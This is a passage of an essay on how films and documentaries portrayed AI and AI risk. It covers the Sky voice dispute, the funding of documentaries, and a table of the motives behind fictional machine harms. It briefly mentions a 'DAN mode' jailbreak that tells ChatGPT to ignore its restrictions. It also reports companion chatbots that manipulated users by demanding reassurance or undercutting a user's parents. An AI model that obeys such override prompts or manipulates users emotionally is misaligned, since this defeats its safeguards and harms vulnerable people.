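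These scores come from a small test of 51 questions with 264 possible answers. The language model also got some of the stories wrong. For instance, it described Skynet as trying to preserve life on the planet, when Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. Most importantly, the test measures whether a model can recognise a good decision, which is easier than making one with something at stake. Sermanet and colleagues say that their rules are for research and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

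### What engineers and companies borrowed

Roboticists have borrowed TARS's way of moving. Christopher Nolan wanted a machine with no face, arms or legs, built from metal slabs that could separate and turn. For *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a 25-centimetre version that weighs just under a kilogram, has seven powered joints, and can walk and roll as TARS does in the film. When it rolls, the corners of its legs touch the ground in turn, like the spokes of a wheel with no rim. A program practising in simulation discovered further ways for the robot to move. The robot shows that an odd body from a film can work, but it has no bearing on TARS's honesty or loyalty.

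Samantha has had more influence on products. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) lists *Her* among the stories that inspired the makers of AI technology. In September 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Johansson to provide a voice for the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, but she declined. In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), she recalled him saying that her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy about the technology.

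In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her" on X. Johansson said that even her closest friends couldn't tell the voice from her own. According to Isegoria's *The voice of Sky is not Scarlett Johansson’s* (2024), she thought Altman's post implied that the similarity was intentional. Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*, reports that her lawyer contacted Altman before OpenAI withdrew the voice. Quartz reported that Altman told the press OpenAI had never meant Sky to resemble her and had cast another actress before approaching her.

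These statements don't show whether OpenAI wanted an imitation, but Altman's post invited people to think of the film. A familiar, friendly voice can make people comfortable with a system whether or not it is safe. In *Her*, Samantha's voice helps Theodore fall in love with her, but it isn't why she does him no harm.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) places HAL, built for productivity, and Samantha, built to hold a person's interest, at opposite ends of a range. It presents Samantha as a forerunner of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot. Some people have since had romances with general-purpose chatbots. *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?* describes a Chinese blogger who wrote about her relationship with ChatGPT in "DAN mode", which users create by telling the chatbot to ignore its usual restrictions.

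Some real AI companions let their users go much less readily than Samantha does. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant says her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another participant's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. The companion may have been right about the concert, but it also encouraged her to think that it understood her better than her parents did. Although these accounts can't show how common such behaviour is, they show how an affectionate machine can harm someone by holding on to them, which *Her* leaves out because Samantha ends the relationship herself.

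## What did documentaries say about AI risk, and who paid for them?

Unlike the makers of *Her* and *Interstellar*, documentary-makers interested in AI risk could not decide how the machines in their films would turn out. They had no superintelligence to film, so they had to work with existing machines and experts' guesses about future ones. A lot therefore depended on which experts they chose and who paid to show the film to an audience.

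### Herzog and the fragile network

Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World*, which is mostly about the internet, premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2016. Herzog visits the internet's birthplace at the University of California, Los Angeles, and interviews a family whom strangers tormented online with leaked photographs of their dead daughter. In Green Bank, West Virginia, where a telescope requires a ban on wireless transmissions for ten miles around, he meets people who believe such signals make them ill.

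AI takes up a smaller part of the film. Herzog considers whether robots might replace human company. His interviewees include the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and Elon Musk, who talks mostly about sending people to Mars. At the end, Herzog asks several of them whether the internet can dream of itself, a question about whether a machine could have an inner life rather than whether it is safe.

Herzog was more worried about dependence. He told TechCrunch that people should give up the "false security" they got from digital media, robots and AI, because they overlooked "how vulnerable all this is". For example, a hospital that keeps its prescriptions only on a network could lose patients if the network failed. The hospital would need paper copies rather than alignment research, because the software would have no goal to correct.

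NetScout, which sponsored the film, sells software that monitors networks and defends them against attacks. It could expect to gain if the film made viewers worry about how fragile networks are. But the film also shows a grieving family and people fleeing from wireless signals, who are unlikely subjects for an advertisement, and there is no sign that NetScout chose what Herzog filmed. Critics didn't seem to mind the sponsor, since 92% of 144 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable.

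### From surgery to superintelligence

Chris Paine, the director of *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, became interested in AI through Stephen Hawking. He told The Pitt News that he had thought the threat of superintelligence unlikely and wondered what Hawking was nervous about. Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* opened in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018, three weeks after Hawking's death, and is dedicated to him.

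Paine starts with things computers already do and builds up to superintelligence. Roger's Movie Nation's *Documentary Review* (2018) describes a surgeon who abandons a robot-assisted operation on a brain aneurysm when the odds of success fall. The film also covers the millions of people who may lose jobs in driving and data entry, and Cambridge Analytica, a company that used personal data to target voters. Christine Fox, a former deputy defence secretary, discusses weapons that would kill without a human choosing the target.

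Farnor (2018), in *VOD film review*, singled out a "haunting" scene in which a robotic starfish teaches itself to move, then begins scanning the faces of the people around it without being asked. The scene is good evidence that a learning system can pick up behaviour its makers didn't plan, but not that the robot has any interest in people. Faces are a prominent pattern in a laboratory, and a program that looks for patterns might easily find them.

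Paine called the film a "mash-up" of science fiction and technology, and mixed the interviews with clips from *Forbidden Planet*, *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *Terminator 2*. The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer Dialogue List* (2018) begins with a line from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, "You are my creator, but I am your master". The creature says this because he hates the man who abandoned him. The quotation and the *Terminator* clip therefore prepare viewers for a machine that rebels, which isn't what the experts in the film mainly fear.

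### Musk's immortal dictator

In the film's most dramatic claim, Musk says that an evil human dictator will at least die one day, whereas an AI would live forever, as "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". The argument depends on more than lifespan, because some dictatorships outlast the dictator when a son or colleague takes over, and others end early when somebody overthrows them.

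Suppose rebels have a 3% chance of overthrowing an immortal ruler each year. The ruler would last about 33 years on average, with about a 0.2% chance of lasting two centuries. To rule for 10,000 years on average, it would have to cut the annual risk to 0.01%. Musk therefore needs to show that an AI could prevent nearly every rebellion as well as avoid death. An AI that watched everyone might manage this, as Samaritan nearly does in *Person of Interest*.

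Musk's other claim is stronger because it doesn't require a tyrant. Daily Sabah's *AI could create evil dictator that would live forever, Elon Musk warns* (2018) also quotes him as saying that AI "doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity", because it could have a goal and people might be in the way. Hawking had made the same point with his anthill analogy. Reporters mostly led with the dictator, which made a more exciting headline.

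Musk thought it would be best to spread AI widely, so that no company or small group could develop a "godlike superintelligence" alone. According to GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"*, he also wanted people to connect their brains to computers, which his company Neuralink was working on. He singled out DeepMind as a danger, saying a small software update could let its AI take control of Google's whole system. DeepMind was a rival of OpenAI, which Musk had helped found.

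### The free weekend

Elon Musk paid for anyone to stream *Do You Trust This Computer?* free during its opening weekend. "I think it's important that a lot of people see this movie," he said in a statement printed in BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018). The film was also showing at one cinema in Los Angeles. After that weekend, people had to rent or buy it.

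Musk's sponsorship was different from paying for the film to be made. The Numbers' *Do You Trust This Computer (Documentary)* lists Diamond Docs, Papercut Films and Cinetic as the production and financing companies, and the release as self-distributed. A small film without a distributor had a lot to gain from a famous sponsor. Neither Musk nor the filmmakers appear to have published viewing figures, so it is hard to say how much his money achieved.

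The payment gave a wide audience free access to a film in which Musk criticised a competitor and recommended a technology he was seeking investment in. This is a good reason to check his claims against other people's, but it doesn't show he was insincere. He had been warning about AI since 2014, before either OpenAI or Neuralink existed.

### What the critics objected to

Critics disagreed about whether the film was too alarming. Holley (2018), in *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*, recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had called Musk's predictions "pretty irresponsible" the year before. The critic MaryAnn, in *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, thought the film mentioned AI's benefits only briefly before turning to doom. She also quoted Musk's warning that "we have five years", which she took to mean the time left before computers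 surpass people and escape their control. On that reading, Musk was wrong about the date, since the five years ended in 2023, but his error does not refute the argument about goals, which includes no date.

MaryAnn's more serious complaint was that Paine conflated two problems: a superintelligence that cares as little about people as they do about ants, and the abuse of personal data by companies such as Cambridge Analytica. A strict privacy law might stop the data abuse, but would do little about a superintelligence that learned from lawful data. She granted that the problems are connected, because an AI trained on so much data could learn to manipulate people better than any company can.

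Paine's *Director's Statement* of August 2018 supports her complaint. It begins with the risks Hawking had called "existential", then describes the film's biggest concern as the "existential threat posed by autonomous weapons". Hawking had meant superintelligence, but an autonomous weapon can be quite simple. Stuart Russell explains in the film that one person with a little program could use such weapons to kill on a huge scale.

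Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI* also criticised Paine for letting people from AI companies predict trouble without asking what they were doing to prevent it. For example, he shows Rana el Kaliouby, the head of Affectiva, teaching schoolchildren how her software recognises smiles and frowns, but doesn't mention that advertisers could use it to sell them things. Sean Gourley warns that AI will put millions out of work, but Paine doesn't ask about Gourley's own company, Primer, whose first customers included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm.

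Paine told The Pitt News that top researchers were extremely hard to get for interviews, partly because they earned seven-figure salaries and didn't want to seem too cautious while governments were putting millions into the field. Most of those who agreed believed in AI and had built their careers on it. He was struck that even they admitted to being "a little concerned" when he asked.

El Kaliouby's admission carries some weight because she had nothing obvious to gain by making her own industry sound dangerous. But Paine got these answers by asking people whether anything worried them, and almost any expert could think of something. The film therefore shows what some experts feared, but not how many were afraid or how much. GeekWire's reviewer had the impression that Thrun, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and David Ferrucci, who developed IBM's Watson, were less fearful than Musk and Russell.

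The film's short length made it harder to explore such differences. Paine had hundreds of hours of interviews for a 78-minute film. Even without clips or robot footage, his 26 interviewees would have averaged three minutes each. The Los Angeles Times review *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) called the film "breezy to a fault" and said anyone already following the debate would learn little, but still recommended it as a lively introduction.

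Roger's Movie Nation wanted a call to action at the end of the film. Paine closes with on-screen text saying that AI is a multibillion-dollar industry "with almost no regulations", and Vice wondered why he hadn't asked the industry leaders he interviewed what regulations would work. He replied to such criticism that film-makers don't have all the answers and that audiences can do their own work. Outside the film he proposed measures including a ban on autonomous weapons and regulation of data and of the most general AI systems. He could have asked his interviewees about these without claiming to know the answer.

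### Deaths that had already happened

Maxim Pozdorovkin's *The Truth About Killer Robots*, also from 2018, is about machines that had already been involved in people's deaths. It investigates a robot that killed a man at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015, a self-driving Tesla that hit a truck, and the Dallas police's use of a robot to kill a sniper with a bomb. Viewers can believe that these machines can be dangerous without accepting any forecast. Tesla is connected to both films, because its head warns about a future superintelligence in Paine's.

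The cases have little in common apart from the machines, though. The Dallas police meant their robot to kill, whereas the death at Volkswagen was an accident. Better sensors might prevent a factory accident or a car crash, but they wouldn't affect a police force's decision to use a bomb. None of the cases shows what a machine much cleverer than people would do, so Pozdorovkin's film can't settle the question Paine raised.

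*iHuman* (2019), by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, is mainly about social control and power. She interviewed leading AI researchers, including Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, as well as the civil liberties lawyer Ben Wizner and the human rights lawyer Philip Alston. The lawyers fit her subject because even a perfectly obedient AI could help a government watch its citizens.

### Did the experts change?

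The cast lists don't support the idea that futurists dominated the early documentaries and that AI researchers replaced them as the debate became respectable. In the table, the figures for *Do You Trust This Computer?* count the full cast in the press kit by Papercut Films (2018), while those for the other films count only the principal interviewees.

| Film | People counted | AI and robotics researchers | Some of the others |
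|---|---|---|---|
| *Plug & Pray* (2010) | 8 | 6 | Ray Kurzweil, a futurist |
| *Lo and Behold* (2016) | 6 | 1 | Internet pioneers, a hacker, Musk |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) | 26 | 9 | Entrepreneurs, journalists, a screenwriter |
| *iHuman* (2019) | 10 | 5 | Two lawyers, a journalist, Max Tegmark |

*Plug & Pray*, a German film about robotics, has the largest share of researchers, including Joseph Weizenbaum, a famous critic of his own field. Kurzweil appears in it and again in Paine's film eight years later. Some people would count him as a researcher, which would make the share in *Plug & Pray* even larger.

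The clearer change is that the later films include people connected with the campaign on AI risk. Russell and Tegmark appear in both of the last two, and neither is among the principal interviewees of the first two. Four films are too few to establish a trend, and each director's subject explains much of the difference. Herzog, for example, was making a history of the internet, so he wanted internet pioneers.

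Jonathan Nolan, a screenwriter of *Person of Interest* and *Westworld*, appears in Paine's film as a commentator on real AI. His warning was more modest than Musk's. He said AI "won't have to actually be that smart" to be massively disruptive. GeekWire also preferred his view of brain implants. On stage with Musk at a festival the month before, Nolan had said he was keeping his brain "air-gapped", meaning disconnected from any network.

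### The films of 2025 and 2026

In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), leading experts discuss AI's dangers and promises, as in Paine's film. Its co-director Daniel Roher makes himself the main character, a man about to become a father who wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. This gives the interviews a personal purpose that Paine's lacked. Roher also had a proper distributor, Focus Features, and reviews were generally good, but the film took only $1.3 million at the box office, or about 100,000 admissions at $13 a ticket.

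Filmmakers still had difficulty getting interviews. When Adam Bhala Lough couldn't get one with Sam Altman of OpenAI, he had a chatbot made to imitate him and built *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025) around it. Lough could talk to the chatbot, but he couldn't hold Altman to anything it said about OpenAI's plans.

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance the day before Roher's film, rejects the idea that Roher and Paine took seriously. Veatch told Documentary magazine that it was "a lie" that a computer can think and will replace humanity. Her film traces the history of AI through the eugenics beliefs of some of Silicon Valley's founders. She concludes that "artificial intelligence" is now only a marketing tagline, according to the Sundance Institute's *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*.

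Veatch may be right about the marketing, but the origin of a field's name doesn't show what its products can do. Her point about funding is stronger. She said she got no money for the film and made it with her webcam, and that critical films about technology are difficult to fund "especially now that all of the distribution companies are tech companies". Not all of them are, since ITVS, an American public television organisation, distributes her film. But a film-maker who hopes to sell a documentary to Amazon or Apple has an obvious reason to be careful about criticising them.

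## Are these machines dangerous through malice, bad goals or awakening?

A motive model is a story's account of why its machine does harm, and three models cover most of the decade's fictional films and series about AI. A malicious machine is hostile to people and wants to hurt them. The creature from *Frankenstein*, whom Chris Paine quotes at the start of his documentary, similarly does harm out of hatred. A machine with a misspecified goal does harm by following a badly stated instruction. An awakened machine turns on people because it has become conscious.

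One way to tell the models apart is to change only one thing about the machine and ask whether it would still do harm. The change could be that the machine feels no hostility, that its makers stated its goal correctly, or that it is not conscious. Russell's factory software, for instance, drains the river without hating anyone or feeling anything, but it would have left the town enough water if the owner had mentioned the town's needs.

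Harm can depend on several things at once, as a fire needs both fuel and air. The test of changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a robot guard hates visitors and also has orders to keep a building empty at any cost. If either is enough to make it attack visitors, changing only one won't stop the attacks, and neither will seem to matter. It is therefore worth changing both together as well.

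People can also cause the harm, by using a machine to hurt or control others or by mistreating the machine, so the table has a column for human misuse. "Yes" means the harm would probably not have happened without the cause at the top of the column.

| Work | Harm | Hostility | Badly stated goal | Consciousness | Human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* | The world loses its electricity when people stop Will | No | No | No | No |
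| *Person of Interest* | Samaritan rigs elections and kills people | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| *Age of Ultron* | Ultron tries to wipe out humanity | Partly | Probably | Unclear | No |
| *Automata* | The robots leave humanity to die out | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| *Chappie* | Chappie commits crimes for a gang | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Rick and Morty* | The car kills one man and paralyses another | No | Yes | No | No |
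| *Silicon Valley* | PiperNet breaks encryption | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Elementary* | Bella's creator dies in front of its screen | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Ex Machina* | Ava kills Nathan and abandons Caleb | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| *Upgrade* | STEM takes over Grey's body | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| *I Am Mother* | Mother wipes out humanity | No | Probably | No | No |
| *Westworld* (hosts) | The hosts kill people | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
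| *Westworld* (Rehoboam) | Forecasts deny people work and families | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| *Black Mirror*, "Hated in the Nation" | Robot bees kill people | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Black Mirror*, "White Christmas" | Digital copies suffer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Big Hero 6* | Baymax tries to kill Callaghan | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Her* | Samantha leaves Theodore | No | No | Unclear | No |

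The table is an interpretation of a chosen set of works, not a count of all films about AI. Choosing a different harm from the same story can also change the answers. For example, Chappie's crimes for the gang don't require hostility, but he is furious when he beats Vincent Moore nearly to death.

The machine's own hostility is a clear cause in only one of the seventeen rows, while human misuse is a cause in nine. In "Hated in the Nation", the malice comes from Scholes, who hijacks the bees.

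### The hard cases

Ultron resembles the robot guard, because his mission and his resentment of Stark could each lead to a disaster without the other.

Samaritan is hard to classify because people would disagree about whether its goal is correct. Greer wants an AI to rule, and Samaritan does, so he would find nothing to correct. The people it kills would say that its goal leaves out their freedom and their lives. Wording the goal better wouldn't have saved them, because Greer didn't want a different one. A system that does exactly what its owner wants is safe for other people only if the owner cares about them. Rehoboam raises the same problem, since Serac shares its aim of keeping humanity under guidance.

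Ava may be pursuing Nathan's goal or her own. If she escapes because Nathan built her to try, he stated the goal badly by leaving out that nobody should get hurt. A machine with the full instruction would have let Caleb out. But if she wants freedom for herself, as Garland believed, she would not have been content to stay however Nathan worded the goal. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a review of research, describes studies that take the second view, treating Ava and Samantha as "feminist robots" who seek independence from a male creator or partner.

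The *Westworld* hosts are the only machines in the table whose harm clearly depends on hostility. That hostility is a reaction to decades of abuse, so "malice" is a misleading word for it, and the hosts are poor evidence that a machine might turn evil by itself. Consciousness is marked "partly" because the series presents the hosts' awakening as the start of their revolt, although Dolores could kill long before she awakened.

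In "White Christmas", consciousness matters because it lets the copies suffer when Matt and the police torment them. The copies don't turn on anyone when they become aware.

### Why campaigners set malice and consciousness aside

People who worried about AI risk wanted the public to think about goals. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* has a long section on myths, also published separately as *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The section discusses a typical headline, Hawking's warning that the rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind. Such articles usually come with a picture of an armed robot, and the institute thinks they combine as many as three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

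The institute argues that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. If a driverless car hits you, your injuries are the same whether or not the car has experiences. Some people object that a machine without a mind can't have goals. The institute responds with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which behaves as though it has the goal of hitting the person it is chasing and endangers them whether or not it feels any sense of purpose.

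To address the fear of evil AI, the institute uses the same anthill example as Hawking. It also imagines a passenger who tells an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. According to the institute, most researchers think a superintelligent AI is unlikely to feel love or hate, and see no reason to expect it to become deliberately kind or cruel, though the institute gives no survey figure for this. If this view is right, Samantha's unexplained kindness in *Her* is as unrealistic as Ultron's rage.

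The third misconception is that an AI needs a robot body to be dangerous. A superintelligent program with an internet connection could pay or trick people into doing physical work for it, much as the Machine in *Person of Interest* hires typists.

Russell and Bostrom also put the danger in a machine's goals and not in hatred, which at least gives engineers something they can check.

The older image persists even among specialists. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other example, followed by HAL. One called the fear of robots taking over "sci-fi-inspired" but said it was perhaps legitimate to some extent.

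### What this argument leaves out

Film-makers have a good reason to give machines human motives. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that science fiction is written as drama for a human audience, not to forecast or assess technology. A machine that seems human or acts for itself helps the drama work, and it may not even be meant to represent AI. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and its robots revolt against the people who exploit them. The play's point doesn't depend on whether real machines resent their work.

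This defends film-makers against the charge of getting AI wrong, but it doesn't make their films good explanations of AI risk. Drama doesn't always need a hostile machine either. The car in *Rick and Morty* has no grudge against anyone, and the conflict comes from Summer's growing horror at what it does to protect her.

Consciousness may be irrelevant to whether a machine can hurt people, but it matters a great deal morally. Tegmark, the institute's president, thinks so too. According to IEEE Spectrum, the worst future in his *Life 3.0* is one where humanity dies out and a highly intelligent AI with no consciousness replaces it. He thinks a universe with nobody to appreciate it would be a meaningless "waste of space". This view about what would be worth having after we are gone is compatible with the driverless car argument, which is only about what could kill us.

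Scholars who study what people might owe to machines have often started from fiction. A keyword search reported in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) found "science fiction" in 101 academic works, 37.4% of those searched, and Asimov's name in 71. By contrast, Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) classed the question of whether we have moral obligations to AI as "pure fiction", a category for lessons from the screen that match no concern of AI professionals. Its reason was that AI with general, human-like intelligence was still a long way off, which may justify studying the question later but doesn't make it fictional.

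Of the two dangers the institute considers most likely, it lists human misuse first, meaning AI that somebody has programmed to do something devastating, such as an autonomous weapon in the wrong hands. It adds that the makers of such weapons would design them to be very hard to switch off, so that an enemy couldn't stop them, and that people could then lose control of them. Misuse can therefore lead to the loss of control that campaigners also fear from a badly stated goal. Something similar happens in "Hated in the Nation", where switching the bees off triggers the largest attack.

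Films depicted misuse long before the 2010s. In a thesis on technology companies as film villains, Poerio (2022) found patterns including military ties and the abuse of AI in major science fiction films spanning nearly forty years.

### Were the 2010s different?

Several researchers have analysed larger sets of films. Hammele, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, sorted 71 feature films from 1970 to 2020 into stories of threat, liberation and relationship. She chose Western films in which an AI takes part in the action on a near-future Earth, and left out cyborgs. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, gives figures for each group, which add up to 70:

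| Story | Films | Divided into |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 29 | 15 with a threat to all of society, 14 with a threat to individuals |
| Liberation | 21 | 11 with an adult AI, 10 with a childlike one |
| Relationship | 20 | 13 romances, 4 friendships, 3 between parent and child |

Hammele found that the machines in threat films from the 1970s to the 1990s were dangerous mainly because they were strong or hard to destroy. In the 2010s they relied more on cunning, manipulation and networks, as Ava, STEM and Samaritan do. She also found that films mixed the three kinds of story more often from 2010 on, and that AI almost always stood for something else.

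These are changes in method and plot, not in motive. A machine can manipulate people because it hates them or because it has a badly stated goal, and Hammele's threat group can include both. The sample is also small for comparing decades. It has 71 films over five decades, or about 14 per decade, so one film changes an average decade's percentages by about seven points.

A much larger count, Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, found less change. It used a model trained to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and decide whether each film had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or a foe. AI became more common on screen in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, but it was a villain about half the time throughout the last seventy years. The article doesn't report the model's error rate.

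The share of villains could also stay the same while their motives change a lot. Suppose two decades each have 100 films about AI and 50 villainous machines. If 40 of the villains hate people in the first decade and only 10 do in the second, the share of villains is 50% both times, but the second decade's stories are much closer to Russell's argument.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used software to group the vocabulary in synopses of 113 films. The largest of its six groups, "antagonist", contains 27% of the text that the software could classify. The group's typical words include "door", "gun", "truck" and "window". A reader can tell from these words that there is a chase, but not why the machine is chasing anyone. Another group's typical words include "enigma" and "coop", probably from *The Imitation Game* and Cooper's nickname in *Interstellar*, so a few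 long synopses may have strongly influenced the groups.

The best evidence on awakening comes mostly from books. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with science fiction experts to score 115 fictional AIs from 0 to 1 on traits including consciousness and friendliness, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Consciousness | Friendliness |
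|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure, such as Skynet | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| "Buddies", such as HAL | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Simple machines | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The simple machines are about as unfriendly as the buddies, which are conscious, and the other two conscious types are friendlier than both. This does not fit the idea that waking up usually makes fictional machines hostile, which would make the conscious types the least friendly. But the differences in friendliness were not statistically significant, and only seven of the 115 AIs first appeared in films.

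Other research covers different questions. Cambridge researchers narrowed more than 1,400 films down to 142 and studied how few of the fictional AI scientists were women, according to *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI, says study* (2023). Sci-fi Interfaces (2018) compared the lessons of films and series with recommendations in manifestos about AI, and found 22 of the recommendations on screen and 27 missing. A critic in The Conversation thought films had questioned the fear of AI more in recent decades, but this was an impression rather than a count.

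The 2010s therefore differ from other decades in the number of films about AI and, in Hammele's smaller sample, in how the machines threaten people. None of these studies counts motives by decade. Researchers could do that by taking a random sample of films from each decade and having two people apply the test to every film separately. Osawa and colleagues' two raters agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they were rating traits such as how human an AI looks, and two people would find it much harder to agree on why Ava leaves Caleb behind in Ex Machina.

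## Did ideas pass between the risk debate and the screen?

A screenwriter can get the idea of a machine with a badly stated goal from the story of King Midas, without having heard of Russell or Bostrom. A similarity between a film and an argument is therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other.

The best evidence of influence is a maker's own statement naming a source, as long as the dates fit. A documented adviser shows contact, but advisers often arrive when the script is nearly finished. A technical phrase in the dialogue shows only that a writer had come across it somewhere. Resemblance alone can wrongly suggest borrowing. Alex Garland said that *Ex Machina* draws a parallel between AI and the atomic bomb, Greg Plageman of *Person of Interest* compared the race for AI to the Manhattan Project, and Russell compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The bomb is so well known that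 each could have made the comparison independently.

### The book behind *Ex Machina*

In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, Garland recalled a friend who believed, like the physicist Roger Penrose, that something about consciousness makes a sentient machine impossible. Garland instinctively disliked the idea and began reading about AI to keep up with his friend. He found *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, the Imperial College roboticist, who approaches consciousness as something physical and doesn't expect to meet an insurmountable obstacle. Garland said the idea for the film came to him while he was trying to understand such arguments.

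Shanahan remembers a slightly smaller role for his book. In Holmes's *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan*, he says Garland emailed him in 2013 about a film already in progress and told him the book had helped "crystallize" some of Garland's ideas. Both men agree that the book influenced the film, but their accounts differ on whether it prompted the film or helped refine it.

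Shanahan's advice mattered much less. He said in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017) that the script was "95% done" when he first saw it, that he corrected a few small phrases, and that he wasn't sure he had ever officially been an adviser. He advised against Ava's smile when she is alone because he thought it was too human, but Garland kept it. Garland also gave him a window on one of Caleb's computer screens to fill. Shanahan wrote a short program for it that calculates prime numbers and, when run, prints the ISBN of his book.

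Another reader of the script, whom Garland didn't name, had more effect on it. This reader pointed out that the judge in a proper Turing test can't see the machine, so Garland wrote the speech in which Nathan explains why he wants a different test. Shanahan says he had no input into the test. The Independent names the geneticist Adam Rutherford as a second adviser, but Garland had sent the script to several people, so the unnamed reader may have been someone else.

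*Ex Machina* therefore has a well-documented source, but that source isn't about AI risk. Shanahan's book draws heavily on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that we treat other people as fellow creatures because of how they behave, without first working out from evidence that they are conscious. Caleb gradually comes to treat Ava this way. The book's influence helps explain why the film focuses so much on whether she has a mind, but it has little bearing on Nathan's failure to confine her.

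Garland knew about the 2015 open letter by the time the film reached America, and he objected to it. He accepted that AIs should do what people want, "provided they're not self-aware". He thought self-aware AIs would have rights and that people shouldn't try to control them.

### What Nolan read and whom he asked

Jonathan Nolan had more direct contact with people in the debate. Semafor reports that he sought out Elon Musk and two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and that he credits them and his writers for the technical details of *Person of Interest*. Semafor paraphrases him, gives no dates, and doesn't specify which details came from whom. The series includes a gunfight over games consoles, which the characters want for their graphics chips, and an AI that steals generators because it needs energy. An expert could have suggested either detail without discussing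 whether AI was dangerous.

In Press and Appearances' *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (2013), Nolan also said that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books had struck him, although he found parts of them "highly speculative". He was interested in what follows if computers keep improving at a steady rate. If they double in ability every two years, and people need two years to establish that a machine has become as clever as they are, it will be twice as clever by the time they know. This differs from Good's intelligence explosion, in which the machine does the improving.

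Plageman used the vocabulary of the risk debate. Maass interviewed him for *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, which is written from the viewpoint of a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Plageman called AI "the next great existential risk to the world" and told people to look up DeepMind. He worried that young billionaires were buying AI companies, and that one of them might build a machine without considering whether it cared about people. Finch also uses the phrase "existential risk" in the series.

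In early 2015, Nolan told io9 that the media was full of warnings from Musk and Hawking. Those warnings could have encouraged the writers to develop Samaritan further, but they came too late to have inspired its invention. Samaritan came into being at the end of the previous season, in spring 2014. Musk made his demon remark that October, and Hawking gave his BBC interview in December.

### How the other works compare

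The table adds some of the decade's other works, with the strongest link for each from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Work | Link | What the link concerns |
|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | The Future of Life Institute made it | Autonomous weapons |
| *Ex Machina* | Garland names Shanahan's book | Consciousness |
| *Person of Interest* | Nolan names Kurzweil; Semafor adds Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman | Growth in machine intelligence; technical details |
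| *Transcendence* | The idea came from talk of the singularity; two Berkeley scientists checked the script | Superintelligence; uploading and nanotechnology |
| *Interstellar* | The physicist Kip Thorne advised Nolan | Physics, not AI |
| *Elementary* | A character attributes the button story to an AI conference | Instrumental goals |
| *Age of Ultron* | Popular Science compared Ultron's plan to an idea of Bostrom's | Misspecified goals |

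A work with a strong link to the debate doesn't necessarily explain AI risk better. Rick's car in *Rick and Morty* illustrates misspecified goals more clearly than anything in *Ex Machina*, although the show's writers don't seem to have started from the debate.

### Surveillance, older stories and DeepMind

The debate and the screen may also have resembled each other because both drew on the same sources. For *Person of Interest*, the strongest candidate is surveillance. Nolan told World Screen's *Exclusive Interview* that he grew up in Britain when the authorities were installing security cameras because of IRA bombings. Even as a child, he understood that there were more cameras than people to watch them, and he wondered about the crimes they must be recording unseen. While writing *The Dark Knight*, he gave Batman a surveillance system made from everyone's phones. He realised that only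 neural networks could process so much data, and he then put an AI in charge of the cameras in *Person of Interest*.

The makers also had a surveillance expert, Shane Harris, a journalist who wrote *The Watchers* and visited the show a couple of times. He had followed Total Information Awareness, the American project to predict attacks by searching personal data. The Machine is much closer to that project than to anything in Bostrom's book.

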